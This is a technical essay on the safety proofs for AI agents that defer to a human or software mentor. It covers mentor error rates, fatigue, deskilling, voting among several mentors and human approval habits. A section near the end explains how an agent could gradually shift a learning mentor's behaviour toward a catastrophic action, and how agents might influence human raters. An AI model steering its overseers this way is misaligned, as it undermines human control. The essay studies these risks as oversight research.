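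### How many chances the mentor gets

Over a million steps, a slipping mentor who always acted would vent about 100 times, if somebody rebuilt the plant after each accident. The journal paper by Plaut and colleagues bounds the number of queries at order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for inputs with n dimensions. That is about 31,600 queries and 3 slips in one dimension, and about 534,000 queries and 53 slips in ten. Even in one dimension, the mentor has only about a 4% chance of answering every query without a slip.

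These figures assume that the mentor acts on every query, but in the journal paper's algorithm the mentor acts only on unfamiliar inputs. The number of those queries is of order T^(n/(n+1)) in n dimensions, so this restriction greatly reduces how often the mentor acts in one dimension, but reduces it much less in ten.

| When the mentor acts, over a million steps | Mentor's actions | Expected slips | Slip rate that keeps the total risk near 1% |
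|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Every query, 1 dimension | 31,600 | 3.2 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Every query, 10 dimensions | 534,000 | 53 | 1 in 53 million |
| Unfamiliar inputs only, 1 dimension | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unfamiliar inputs only, 10 dimensions | 285,000 | 28 | 1 in 28 million |

A longer run lowers the bound on the risk added by the agent's own mistakes, but it gives the mentor more chances to slip. In one dimension with L = 1, raising the horizon from one million to 100 million steps lowers that bound from about 3% to 1%. It also raises the number of unfamiliar inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 and the expected number of mentor slips from 0.1 to 1.

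Kosoy's agent gives the mentor far fewer chances to slip. Its delegations grow with the fourth root of its discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), so a horizon of a million steps allows about 32 delegations and an expected 0.003 slips. However, the proof behind that figure assumes a mentor who never slips. The Golden Handcuffs agent gives its mentors far more chances, because with γ at 0.99 its random stints leave them in control for about three quarters of the first million steps, during which they would slip about 75 times.

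### Queries that become rare but never stop

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of a query tends to zero, but they don't prove how fast. If that probability were 1/t at step t, the agent would ask about 14 times in a million steps. If it were 1/ln t, which also tends to zero, the agent would ask about 78,600 times, and the slipping mentor would have an even chance of wrecking the plant within about 70,000 steps.

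In both cases the agent asks the mentor infinitely often. If each of the mentor's actions has an independent chance p of causing ruin, ruin will eventually happen, as it will for an agent that never stops exploring. But it can take an extremely long time. If the agent asks with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of surviving t steps is about t^(−p). For the slipping mentor, that chance falls to one half after about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps.

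If the query probability fell as 1/t², the agent would ask fewer than two times on average over its whole lifetime, and ruin would not be certain. Whether ruin is certain depends on whether the total number of queries is finite, which Corollary 7 leaves open. In the two-model plant the total is finite, because the pessimistic agent stops asking once it has seen a boost.

The Golden Handcuffs agent never stops handing control to its mentor at random times, so a mentor whose chance of a catastrophic mistake stays fixed above zero will eventually make one. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues runs for a horizon fixed in advance, which limits the number of queries to the mentor. The doubling trick lets it run without a fixed horizon, but also removes that limit.

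### Precautions that put the mentor in control more often

Raising L makes the Golden Handcuffs agent more careful by lowering the expected value of any plan that might lead to the worst reward. In any given situation, a higher L can therefore cause a hand-over but cannot prevent one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove an upper bound on the number of safety hand-overs that is proportional to L. With the settings used earlier (L at 999, γ at 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe), the bound is 69 million hand-overs, enough for about 6,900 slips. Protection against an event that takes ten more bits to describe needs an L about a thousand times as large, which raises the limit to about seven million slips. The real numbers may be much lower than these limits.

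The warm-up that Cohen and Hutter suggest for the pessimistic agent has a similar drawback. In the earlier example for Theorem 11, the agent had at most a 1% chance of ever causing the event. If a warm-up raised the probability of the true environment from 0.001 to 0.9 and β stayed the same, that limit would fall to about 0.001%, a reduction of just under one percentage point. With a slipping mentor, about 100 steps of warm-up add that much risk back. A warm-up of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of ending in a wreck, and one of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance.

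Not all of this risk is extra, because a very pessimistic agent would have asked for help on many of those steps anyway. The operators could also have a second person check each action during the warm-up. But if the mentor sometimes makes mistakes, pessimism and the warm-up both reduce the risk from the agent while increasing the risk from the mentor, so beyond some point more caution can make the plant less safe.

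### After the mentor has caused the event once

Theorem 11 covers an event only until it first happens, which matters for harm that can recur, such as discharging waste into the river. Even if the agent's first discharge has a lifetime limit of 1%, a single accidental discharge by the mentor can leave later ones with no limit.

Cohen and Hutter state in Corollary 14 that, with at least the probability given in Theorem 11, an event that has not yet happened is of no use to the agent. Once the mentor has opened the valve, the corollary no longer applies, and the higher reward from a discharge gives the agent a reason to open it too.

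The loss is limited, because worse harms may still be unprecedented. If the mentor spills ten litres, the events "someone spills more than 1,000 litres at once" and "the total spilled exceeds 1,000 litres" have still not happened. A program can easily recognize both, so the theorem covers them if β is close enough to 1.

Even so, the second event leaves a gap. The agent could release 985 litres, one litre at a time, and the mentor's next ten-litre accident would push the total over the limit. The agent evaluates each plan as if it will carry out all of it itself, so it has no reason to leave a margin for the mentor's accidents. Theorem 11 still holds, because the mentor chose the action that crossed the limit.

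Ebtekar and Cohen's bound counts repeated occurrences, so it can still restrict the agent after the event has happened once. With a large enough L, their agent also hands over control immediately after a simple event first occurs. But if a mentor caused the event by mistake, the agent may hand control to that same mentor.

### When the mentor will probably fail

The model of Plaut and colleagues requires the mentor to give the same answer to the same input, which rules out a mentor who occasionally slips. But a mentor who follows a fixed rule can still be dangerous. If every action the rule prescribes carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps is about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

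If regret is the mentor's survival chance minus the agent's, it cannot exceed 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, even for an agent that wrecks the plant in its first hour, so a bound on it guarantees nothing useful. Logarithmic regret still distinguishes between agents. An agent that survives with probability e^(−100.03) has a logarithmic regret of 0.03 and is about 3% less likely to survive than the mentor, while one that is certain to fail has infinite regret. But a small logarithmic regret shows only that the agent is hardly worse than a mentor who is almost certain to fail.

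In a draft of the conference paper, Plaut and colleagues point out that their convergence rates also limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe with a mentor who occasionally causes a catastrophe. The table applies the draft's one-dimensional rate, T^(−1/3), to agents designed for three horizons.

| Horizon | Mentor's survival chance | Limit on the difference | Agent's guaranteed survival chance |
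|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 90.5% | 10% | About 80% |
| 10,000 steps | 36.8% | 4.6% | About 32% |
| 100,000 steps | 0.005% | 2.2% | None |

The difference form is therefore useful for short runs and becomes empty at about 35,000 steps.

### Errors the mentor makes every time

Local generalization limits what a systematic error can look like. It follows from the inequality, although neither paper draws this conclusion, that the mentor's action in a state x can add at most

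L · (distance from x to x′)

to the risk of following, at x, the mentor's advice for another state x′. With L at 0.5, an action that adds a 10% risk is possible only if the mentor never recommends an action that would be safe at x in any state closer than 0.2. The mentor's error in a state can be only slightly worse than the advice from nearby states.

An isolated error violates this premise. Suppose the alarm mentor vents whenever the pressure gauge reads between 0.70 and 0.71 and holds at every other reading. Venting is certain to wreck the plant, whereas holding, as the mentor does at readings just outside that range, would have been safe. No finite L satisfies the inequality, so the theorem does not apply.

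This depends on the encoding. If the alarm is a separate input that reads 0 or 1, every state with the alarm is at least 1 away from every state without it, and L = 1 is enough. The theorem then applies but gives no protection. The agent finds the first alarm unfamiliar and asks, the mentor vents, and the agent has no regret because it did what the mentor would have done.

A mentor who is wrong almost everywhere can also satisfy the premise. If a mentor boosts at every pressure, the recommendation never changes, so the inequality holds for any L and the agent has only one policy to learn. In the plant with the pressure gauge, if pressures are spread evenly, constant boosting carries an average risk of 4% an hour and wrecks the plant after about 25 hours on average. The agent copies this mentor perfectly and has zero regret.

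Consistent errors can also mislead more than random ones. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tests this in simulations where agents learn from both an expert's data and their own trials. A "mistaken" expert sometimes gives data from the best action and otherwise from a random wrong one. An "adversarial" expert's wrong data comes instead from an action that would be best in a different world. At worst, the mistaken expert did not improve the agents' results. When the adversarial expert was rarely right, the agents did worse than with no expert, because the data convinced them that they were in the other world. The experiments do not involve irreversible harm, so they show only the effect on learning.

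### Finding and testing a nearly perfect mentor

Plaut and colleagues' own answer is to use a mentor who is almost always safe. The table of slip rates shows what this requires over a million steps. In one dimension, a mentor who acts on every query can slip at most once in 3.2 million actions if the total risk is to stay within 1%. That is 32 times the slip rate allowed for a mentor who always acts. In ten dimensions, it is less than twice the rate.

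Of the four lines of work, only Kosoy's has a result that allows the mentor a definite rate of unsafe actions. The regret bound in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* is at least of order δ(1−γ)^(−3/4), where δ is the chance per step of unsafe behaviour in a dangerous state. At the slipping mentor's rate, this is 0.1 for a horizon of 10,000 steps. For a million steps it is about 3, and since regret cannot exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. The result also requires that the mentor never slip in safe states.

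Operators could test candidate mentors before trusting them, but confirming a very low error rate takes a long time. To be 95% sure that a mentor slips less than once in N decisions, a tester needs about 3N decisions without a slip. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 decisions, or about seven months at one decision a minute around the clock. For one in 3.2 million, it is about 18 years.

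Such tests are also a poor guide to systematic errors, because the agent does not ask about a random sample of situations. Suppose the alarm appears once in a million hours. A test on 300,000 ordinary hours has a 74% chance of missing it. In operation, an agent that asks about 1,000 unfamiliar inputs in a million hours will probably ask about the alarm if it appears. That makes the alarm about 1,000 times as common among the mentor's decisions as among ordinary hours. A tester would have to look for such situations deliberately.

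### Requiring mentors to agree

Several mentors could check one another. Suppose two mixed mentors must both name an action before anyone takes it, and each independently vents by mistake once in 10,000 choices. They then both vent only once in 100 million decisions. Requiring agreement also makes rare but useful actions rarer. Each mentor boosts 5% of the time, so they agree on a boost only 0.25% of the time, and the average wait for a demonstration rises from 20 requests to 400. Somebody must also supply a safe default for when the mentors disagree.

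The calculation assumes that the mentors err independently. Suppose each of three mentors slips once in 10,000 choices, but a tenth of those slips have a common cause, such as a misleading display, that affects all three at once. A majority vote then errs about once in 100,000 decisions, compared with once in 33 million if every slip were independent. If all three mentors learned the same wrong response to the alarm, the vote does not help.

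*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proposes a rule for combining k AI models without knowing which are safe. Each round, the rule draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model. It averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give that candidate, divides this by the average over all k models, and accepts the candidate with the resulting probability. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest s models.

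With three mentors and s = 2, the rule never vents if only one of them might, because the two lowest probabilities of venting are both zero. But if all three vent once in 10,000 choices, the ratio is 1 and the rule vents as often as they do. The rule compares the mentors' probabilities rather than their separate answers, so it does not filter out slips that all of them are equally likely to make. It also requires those probabilities as input, which a language model can supply but a person cannot.

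The choice of s also matters. Suppose the alarm is showing and two of the three mentors always vent in response, while the third holds. With s = 2, the rule never accepts holding and accepts venting with probability one half in each round, so it has almost certainly vented after ten rounds. With s = 1, it always abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by using failed rounds to identify and exclude models that are unsafe for a particular task, but it considers groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones, unlike the group in this example.

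### Mentors with a formal proof of safety

Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that formal verification might establish the safety of more capable or adventurous mentors. A program proven never to vent has a slip rate of zero, so it could act a million times without adding to the risk. Proving that the steady mentor never vents is trivial.

A proof, however, needs a precise statement of what the program must avoid. Cohen and Hutter developed their agent for cases where nobody can specify every bad outcome. If somebody could, they note, designers could build an agent that avoids those outcomes directly. Verification is therefore most useful for known dangers, while these agents are meant to protect against unknown ones as well. A proof about venting, for example, does not cover a harm that nobody thought to include.

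The proof must also cover every situation in which the agent might hand over control, including those the verified program would never have entered alone. It normally relies on a model of how the plant responds, and if that model is wrong, the program may make a systematic error that no test of its reasoning would reveal.

### Abstaining instead of asking

An agent that never asks a mentor is not exposed to a mentor's errors. *Learning When Not to Learn* replaces the mentor with a safe default action. The agent can always abstain for a reward of zero instead of committing to its existing policy, which earns at most 1 a step but can lose any amount.

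The algorithm measures unfamiliarity by distance from a central input, where committing is known to be beneficial. It always abstains on inputs farther than about ln T from that centre. It divides the remaining region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and records the average reward from committing in each. It then adds two allowances to this average, one for noise, which shrinks as observations accumulate, and one for variation within the cube. If the total is still below zero, it abstains in that cube from then on. Otherwise it commits.

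Inside the trusted region, the agent therefore learns by trial and error. This is tolerable under the assumption that the reward from committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. The reward is positive at the centre, so at distance d the expected loss is less than L·d. Over a million steps the trusted radius is about 14, so with L = 1 the expected loss from a single bad decision is at most about 14 units.

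The proof also assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the agent knows L and the noise level. Expected regret is then of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise and P is the probability of an input that far from the centre. The first term is the cost of learning, and the second is the cost of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. For any fixed distribution, both grow more slowly than T. With all constants and L + σ² set to 1, however, the first term alone exceeds T until about 25 million steps in one dimension and about 10³⁹⁰ steps in ten.

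Two impossibility results show that the agent must be cautious and that caution is not always enough. If the average distance of inputs from the centre is infinite, any algorithm that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret for some reward function. If every input lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because committing may always be worth 1 or always be worth 1 − LT. Committing once to find out can lose about as much as an entire run could gain, but an agent that never commits may miss a reward of 1 at every step.

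The model has no traps, because nothing the agent does affects later inputs, and the paper acknowledges that any particular loss stops being catastrophic if the horizon is long enough. Representing a wrecked plant as a single large loss would make the guarantee of little use. Over a million hours, a wreck loses about 550,000 units compared with holding. L would have to be about 40,000 for such a loss to occur within the trusted region, and an L that large makes the regret bound meaningless. The algorithm would also commit the first time an input fell in a dangerous cube, because it ignores what it has learned from neighbouring cubes and has no evidence yet of the danger.

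## Whether a human mentor stays the same when asked rarely

By the agent's third year, a mentor may be out of practice and may have picked up habits from watching the agent. All four proofs treat the mentor as a fixed rule, but they differ in what that rule can depend on.

### What each proof holds fixed

| Agent | What the mentor's choice may depend on | Random choices allowed | What the agent must know in advance |
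|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | All past actions, observations and rewards | Yes | A countable set of policies that includes the mentor's |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | All past actions, observations and rewards | Yes | Nothing about the mentors |
| Kosoy | The current state | Yes | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them true |
| Plaut and colleagues | The current input | No | A class of policies that includes the mentor's |

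A fixed rule can describe changing behaviour if it depends on the history. "Boost 5% of the time in the first year, then always hold" is one policy in Cohen and Hutter's setting, because the length of the history gives the elapsed time. Their theorems therefore cover a mentor who loses a skill on that schedule, but the benchmark declines as the mentor does. In the two-model plant, the pessimistic agent has about an 81% chance of seeing a boost within the first year, after which it can boost from then on. In the other 19% of runs, the mentor stops boosting before the agent sees a boost, and the plant stays at 0.6 an hour forever. Corollaries 6 and 7 hold in both cases.

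For Kosoy's agent, the state would have to include the calendar. Sanity must then hold in the late states too, where this mentor never takes the optimal action. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for any part of the run, even though the agent would probably have seen a boost within its first few dozen delegations. Uncertainty about whether the mentor's skill will fade also lengthens the horizon needed. If each of two hypotheses splits into one where the skill lasts and one where it fades, the horizon must be 128 times as long to keep the same worst-case regret bound.

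To handle a mentor who changes over time, Plaut and colleagues' agent would need the date as an input. Suppose the mentor in the plant with the pressure gauge becomes more timid, boosting at pressures up to 0.6 at first and only up to 0.5 by the end. This mentor never boosts where boosting is dangerous, so local generalization still holds with L = 0.5. If the mentor instead becomes bolder and ends up boosting at pressures up to 0.7, local generalization fails for every L, because near the new threshold the mentor gives different answers at almost identical pressures, and boosting there carries a 5% risk while holding carries none.

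Even the timid mentor makes learning harder, because a second input dimension raises the horizon needed for a 1% bound from about 10⁸ steps to 10¹². If the policy class has only a finite VC dimension, the clock must also be coarse, because the theorem then requires inputs that are not too concentrated. A clock that shows the exact step confines each input to its own small part of the input space, which forces σ down to 1/T or less and makes the bound useless. A clock that shows only the current tenth of the run would lower σ about tenfold, which would leave the bound useful.

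Assuming a fixed mentor also limits how much the environment can change. Plaut and colleagues let payoffs vary from step to step, but note that local generalization restricts this variation because the mentor's policy is fixed. Suppose wear lowers the highest safe pressure from 0.6 to 0.5. A mentor who keeps boosting up to 0.6 now violates local generalization, and one who adapts no longer follows a fixed policy. The theorem covers neither mentor unless wear is one of the inputs. Cohen and Hutter raise the same difficulty for simpler agents that copy actions they have seen a mentor take, since an action that was safe in a state may no longer be safe there after the environment changes.

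### Why fatigue is harder to represent than age

The mentor's age depends on the time, which can be read from the history. Fatigue and lack of practice depend on how often the mentor has been working, and most of the models leave that out.

In Cohen and Hutter's definitions, the history contains actions, observations and rewards. The agent separately records which actions the mentor chose, and uses that record only to update its beliefs about the mentor. Suppose two runs have identical histories, but the mentor made the last 500 choices in one and the agent made them in the other. The mentor must then choose the next action with the same probabilities in both runs, which a person tired from making 500 choices would not do. Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors face the same restriction, even though their random stints can last hundreds of steps. In Kosoy's model, a delegated action changes the state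 exactly as a direct one does, so the state cannot record fatigue from delegation either.

Labeling each action to show who chose it, a seemingly easy repair, makes the pessimistic agent ask the mentor forever if β is close enough to 1. This result is not in any of the papers, but it follows from the proof of Theorem 11. An action with the agent's label has never happened, and a very short program can recognize one. The agent therefore keeps a world-model in which rewards stop the first time it acts for itself. Every plan it can carry out is then worth zero in the worst case, so it asks the mentor. The mentor's actions carry a different label, so they can never set a precedent for the agent's own.

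The catastrophe model of Plaut and colleagues is more flexible because each input may depend in any way on earlier events, including queries. The input could therefore include a measure of the mentor's recent workload, though this again adds a dimension. Their result about reward doesn't allow this, because there the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Even if a model can represent the mentor's fatigue, this restores only the assumption that the mentor follows a known kind of rule. The tired mentor's actions may still be unsafe. An assumption that the mentor is sane would have to hold even when the mentor is exhausted, and Theorem 11 still doesn't cover the mentor's own actions.

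### Taking over a situation the agent created

Mentors may have to act in situations they would never have reached by themselves. Suppose the plant has a heat level that rises by one with each boost and falls by one with each hold, but never below zero. If the mixed mentor always acts, the heat is at five or above for about one hour in 2.5 million, or one hour every 280 years. An agent that boosts every hour reaches five in five hours. If it then asks for help, the mentor has to handle a hot plant without ever having seen one.

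The more an agent outperforms its mentor, the more often this can happen. Plaut and colleagues largely avoid the problem by keeping the agent close to what the mentor would have done. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the two runs have at least about a 99% chance of staying identical, so the mentor rarely inherits a strange situation.

Ebtekar and Cohen require that mentors never cause a bad event, even when they take over after other policies have acted. This is demanding partly because of how their algorithm divides up control. When the agent hands over control for safety, the mentor acts for one step, after which the agent may resume control or pass it to a different mentor. A random stint ends when its allotted time runs out, even if the mentor is in the middle of something.

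A hand-over can end before the mentor finishes a procedure that is safe only when completed. Suppose a mentor drains the coolant to replace a pump and means to refill it an hour later. If another mentor takes over after the first hour, that mentor must recognize the half-finished repair and know how to complete it. The algorithm lets the designer send consecutive hand-overs to the same mentor, but the designer would have to change the algorithm to make a hand-over last until the repair is complete. The pessimistic agent and Kosoy's agent also query one step at a time, so their mentors can't count on finishing a procedure either.

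### How the agent can change its mentor

None of the agents plans to gain by changing what its mentor will do when asked. The pessimistic agent, Kosoy's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent all choose plans as if they will carry them out alone, and Plaut and colleagues' agent ignores rewards. This removes one motive for manipulation, but an agent that learns from human ratings may still gain by influencing the raters. An agent can also influence its mentor by accident.

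This example is not in any of the papers. Suppose again that ten boosts in a row wreck the plant, and that the mentor at first would never make more than two. But the mentor learns from experience, and is sometimes willing to go one boost beyond the longest harmless run so far. This is a fixed rule that depends on the history, so Cohen and Hutter's setting allows it. An agent free to do anything in the mentor's support could make a run of three boosts, then four, then five, with an hour of holding between runs. It would complete its tenth boost in a row after 59 hours without taking an action outside the support. Corollary 12 would hold throughout but would not protect the plant.

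The mentor could in principle follow the same path alone, but it would probably take far longer if boosts were rare. Theorem 11 still helps, because ten boosts in a row remain unprecedented until the last step. Kosoy's treatment of corruption doesn't help, because it relies on the mentor to avoid actions that lead to corruption, and here the mentor's behaviour changes so gradually that no single step looks like corruption.

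### How rare the requests would be

The proofs imply very different workloads for the mentor. Over 100 million steps, or about three years at one step per second, Kosoy's agent would delegate about once every 12 days on average, ignoring constants. The one-dimensional algorithm of Plaut and colleagues would ask for help about once every 100 seconds, mostly to train its predictor, and it makes these training queries at a constant rate throughout a run. With γ at 0.99, the Golden Handcuffs agent would still leave its mentors in control about 40% of the time at the end of the three years.

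Lack of practice is therefore mainly a concern for the mentors of Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent, which asks about once in 11 days in the two-model plant. Mentors for the other two agents are more likely to be tired or bored. If 1,000 agents share a mentor and each asks once in 1,000 hours, the mentor gets an average of one request an hour and stays in practice, but has to take over a different plant each time. The mentor's fatigue then also depends on requests from the other 999 agents, which an agent's own history doesn't include.

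Plaut acknowledges in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that asking for help may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor. Plaut also notes that people take time to respond, and suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives. The proofs leave out this delay, since their mentors act on the same step as the query.

### People who take back control

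Automated driving provides direct evidence about the delay. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had another task to do. A delay of 26 seconds is negligible for a plant with hourly decisions, but an agent that makes one decision per second would need a safe fallback for 26 steps, which it lacked when it asked for help. The drivers also expected requests, so the experiment doesn't measure how people respond after weeks without one.

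*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, addresses that question more directly. Drivers responded faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and more slowly if they were holding a device such as a phone. A mentor whom the agent asks every 12 days would lack that recent practice and would probably be busy with something else. However, these results cover only speed, and a driver can grab the wheel quickly and still steer badly.

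Rare dangers are also easy to overlook. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Selective asking reduces this problem. Suppose a danger arises once in 10,000 hours, and the agent asks once in 100 hours on average, including every time a danger arises. One request in 100 then involves a danger, compared with one hour in 10,000 for someone who watches constantly. That is still as rare as in the hardest condition of the experiment. Random training queries add routine cases, which makes dangers even rarer among the requests. The 30% figure may not apply to a mentor who has time to investigate, but such a mentor may still tend to miss rare dangers.

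### Which skills fade

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation and must be able to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among those who reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing instrument failures.

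That pattern is bad for a mentor who has to take over situations the agent has created. The plant's mentor might remember how to hold and boost but struggle to work out what state the agent has left the plant in. The sample is small, and these pilots flew regularly, so they had far more practice than a mentor whose query rate tends to zero.

The clearest recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors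 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

If the AI system caused this, a mentor's policy can change within months, and a test passed before deployment is soon out of date. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The doctors also kept performing colonoscopies, with and without AI, so the study is about working alongside AI rather than working rarely. A mentor who has handed nearly all the work to an agent gets less practice than they did and might lose more skill, but the study didn't test that.

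Practice in a simulator could maintain a mentor's skills without adding queries or exposing the plant to errors. The practice would have to include the kinds of situations the agent creates, such as the overheated plant, as well as those the mentor used to face.

### People who approve an agent's requests

Many current AI agents name an action and ask the user to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

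Most of the requests may have been harmless, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rise in interruptions suggests that some users move from checking every action to watching for trouble. Neither figure measures how often people approve something they should have refused. Because these requests are frequent, the data are about habituation rather than lack of practice, and are most relevant to an agent that asks every 100 seconds.

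Approval also makes the mentor's policy depend on the agent. In the four proofs, the mentor chooses an action without hearing a proposal. If the agent instead proposed actions and the mentor approved nearly all of them, the mentor would have some chance of taking almost any action the agent might propose, so the mentor's support would rule out very little. The proposal would also have to be part of the state or input, or else the mentor could give different answers in the same situation. Having the mentor choose before seeing the agent's proposal would avoid both problems.

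### Experiments with help-seeking agents

Researchers have tested help-seeking agents mostly in video games and simulated robotics. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level. When the researchers move it elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the right wall because it has learned the wrong goal.

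Asking for help consistently improved the agent's score, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask for it asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all, and so could not have shown that the coin had moved. A late request does little harm in CoinRun, but in a plant the mentor would take over during or after the damage.

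Plaut reports later CoinRun experiments in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked, so the mentor can finish what it starts, unlike in the one-step queries of the proofs. Two simple rules worked best. Under the first, the agent asks when its most probable action has a probability below some threshold. Under the second, it asks at random on each step, so an agent that has wandered around for a long time is more likely to have asked. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut notes that asking at random on each step succeeds only because reaching the wall does no harm in this game.

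Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger comparison, with 23 methods in 19 environments and more than 2,600 trained policies. The environments were three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. At each step the agent either acted or yielded control to an expert, with a fixed penalty for each step it yielded. The agent had no access to the expert while it learned when to ask, and then faced tasks that differed from its training tasks.

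To choose among candidate rules for asking without the expert, the researchers simulated the real test by training a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks and using the ordinary agent as its expert. Methods that used this simulation did best in 14 of the 19 environments. No single method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more elaborate methods in several. A rule trained directly on the test tasks, with the expert present, did substantially better in ten environments. The existing methods therefore left much room for improvement, mainly because they considered only very simple rules for asking.

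Plaut and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent can measure unfamiliarity perfectly. The tested detectors were far from perfect, so a mentor would receive some requests too late and many unnecessary ones.

Danesh and colleagues used software, not people, as the mentors in their experiments. For the puzzles and games, the experts were neural networks trained on the test tasks until they stopped improving. For the robot arm, they were hand-written programs that could already do each task. Such a network may still fail at some levels, but it does not tire, forget or learn from the agent between the first request and the last. The benchmark lets users vary the experts' competence, though the main comparison used experts that were as good as training could make them. The CoinRun mentor that Plaut describes was also a trained expert.

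Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated experts may not capture the variability and biases of human operators. They also list the fixed penalty for each query and the use of separate episodes as limitations. The fixed penalty makes a request after a month of silence count the same as one after a minute. Because each episode starts afresh, the mentor never has to deal with a situation the agent created in an earlier one.

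In an experiment without a mentor, Plaut and other researchers gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers, and told the models they could quit. Another language model scored the results. With precise instructions on when to quit, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03. Plaut cautions that the improvement may have come from the reminder to be careful rather than from the option to quit. Quitting also works only where stopping is safe, and in this experiment nobody had to take over the unfinished task.
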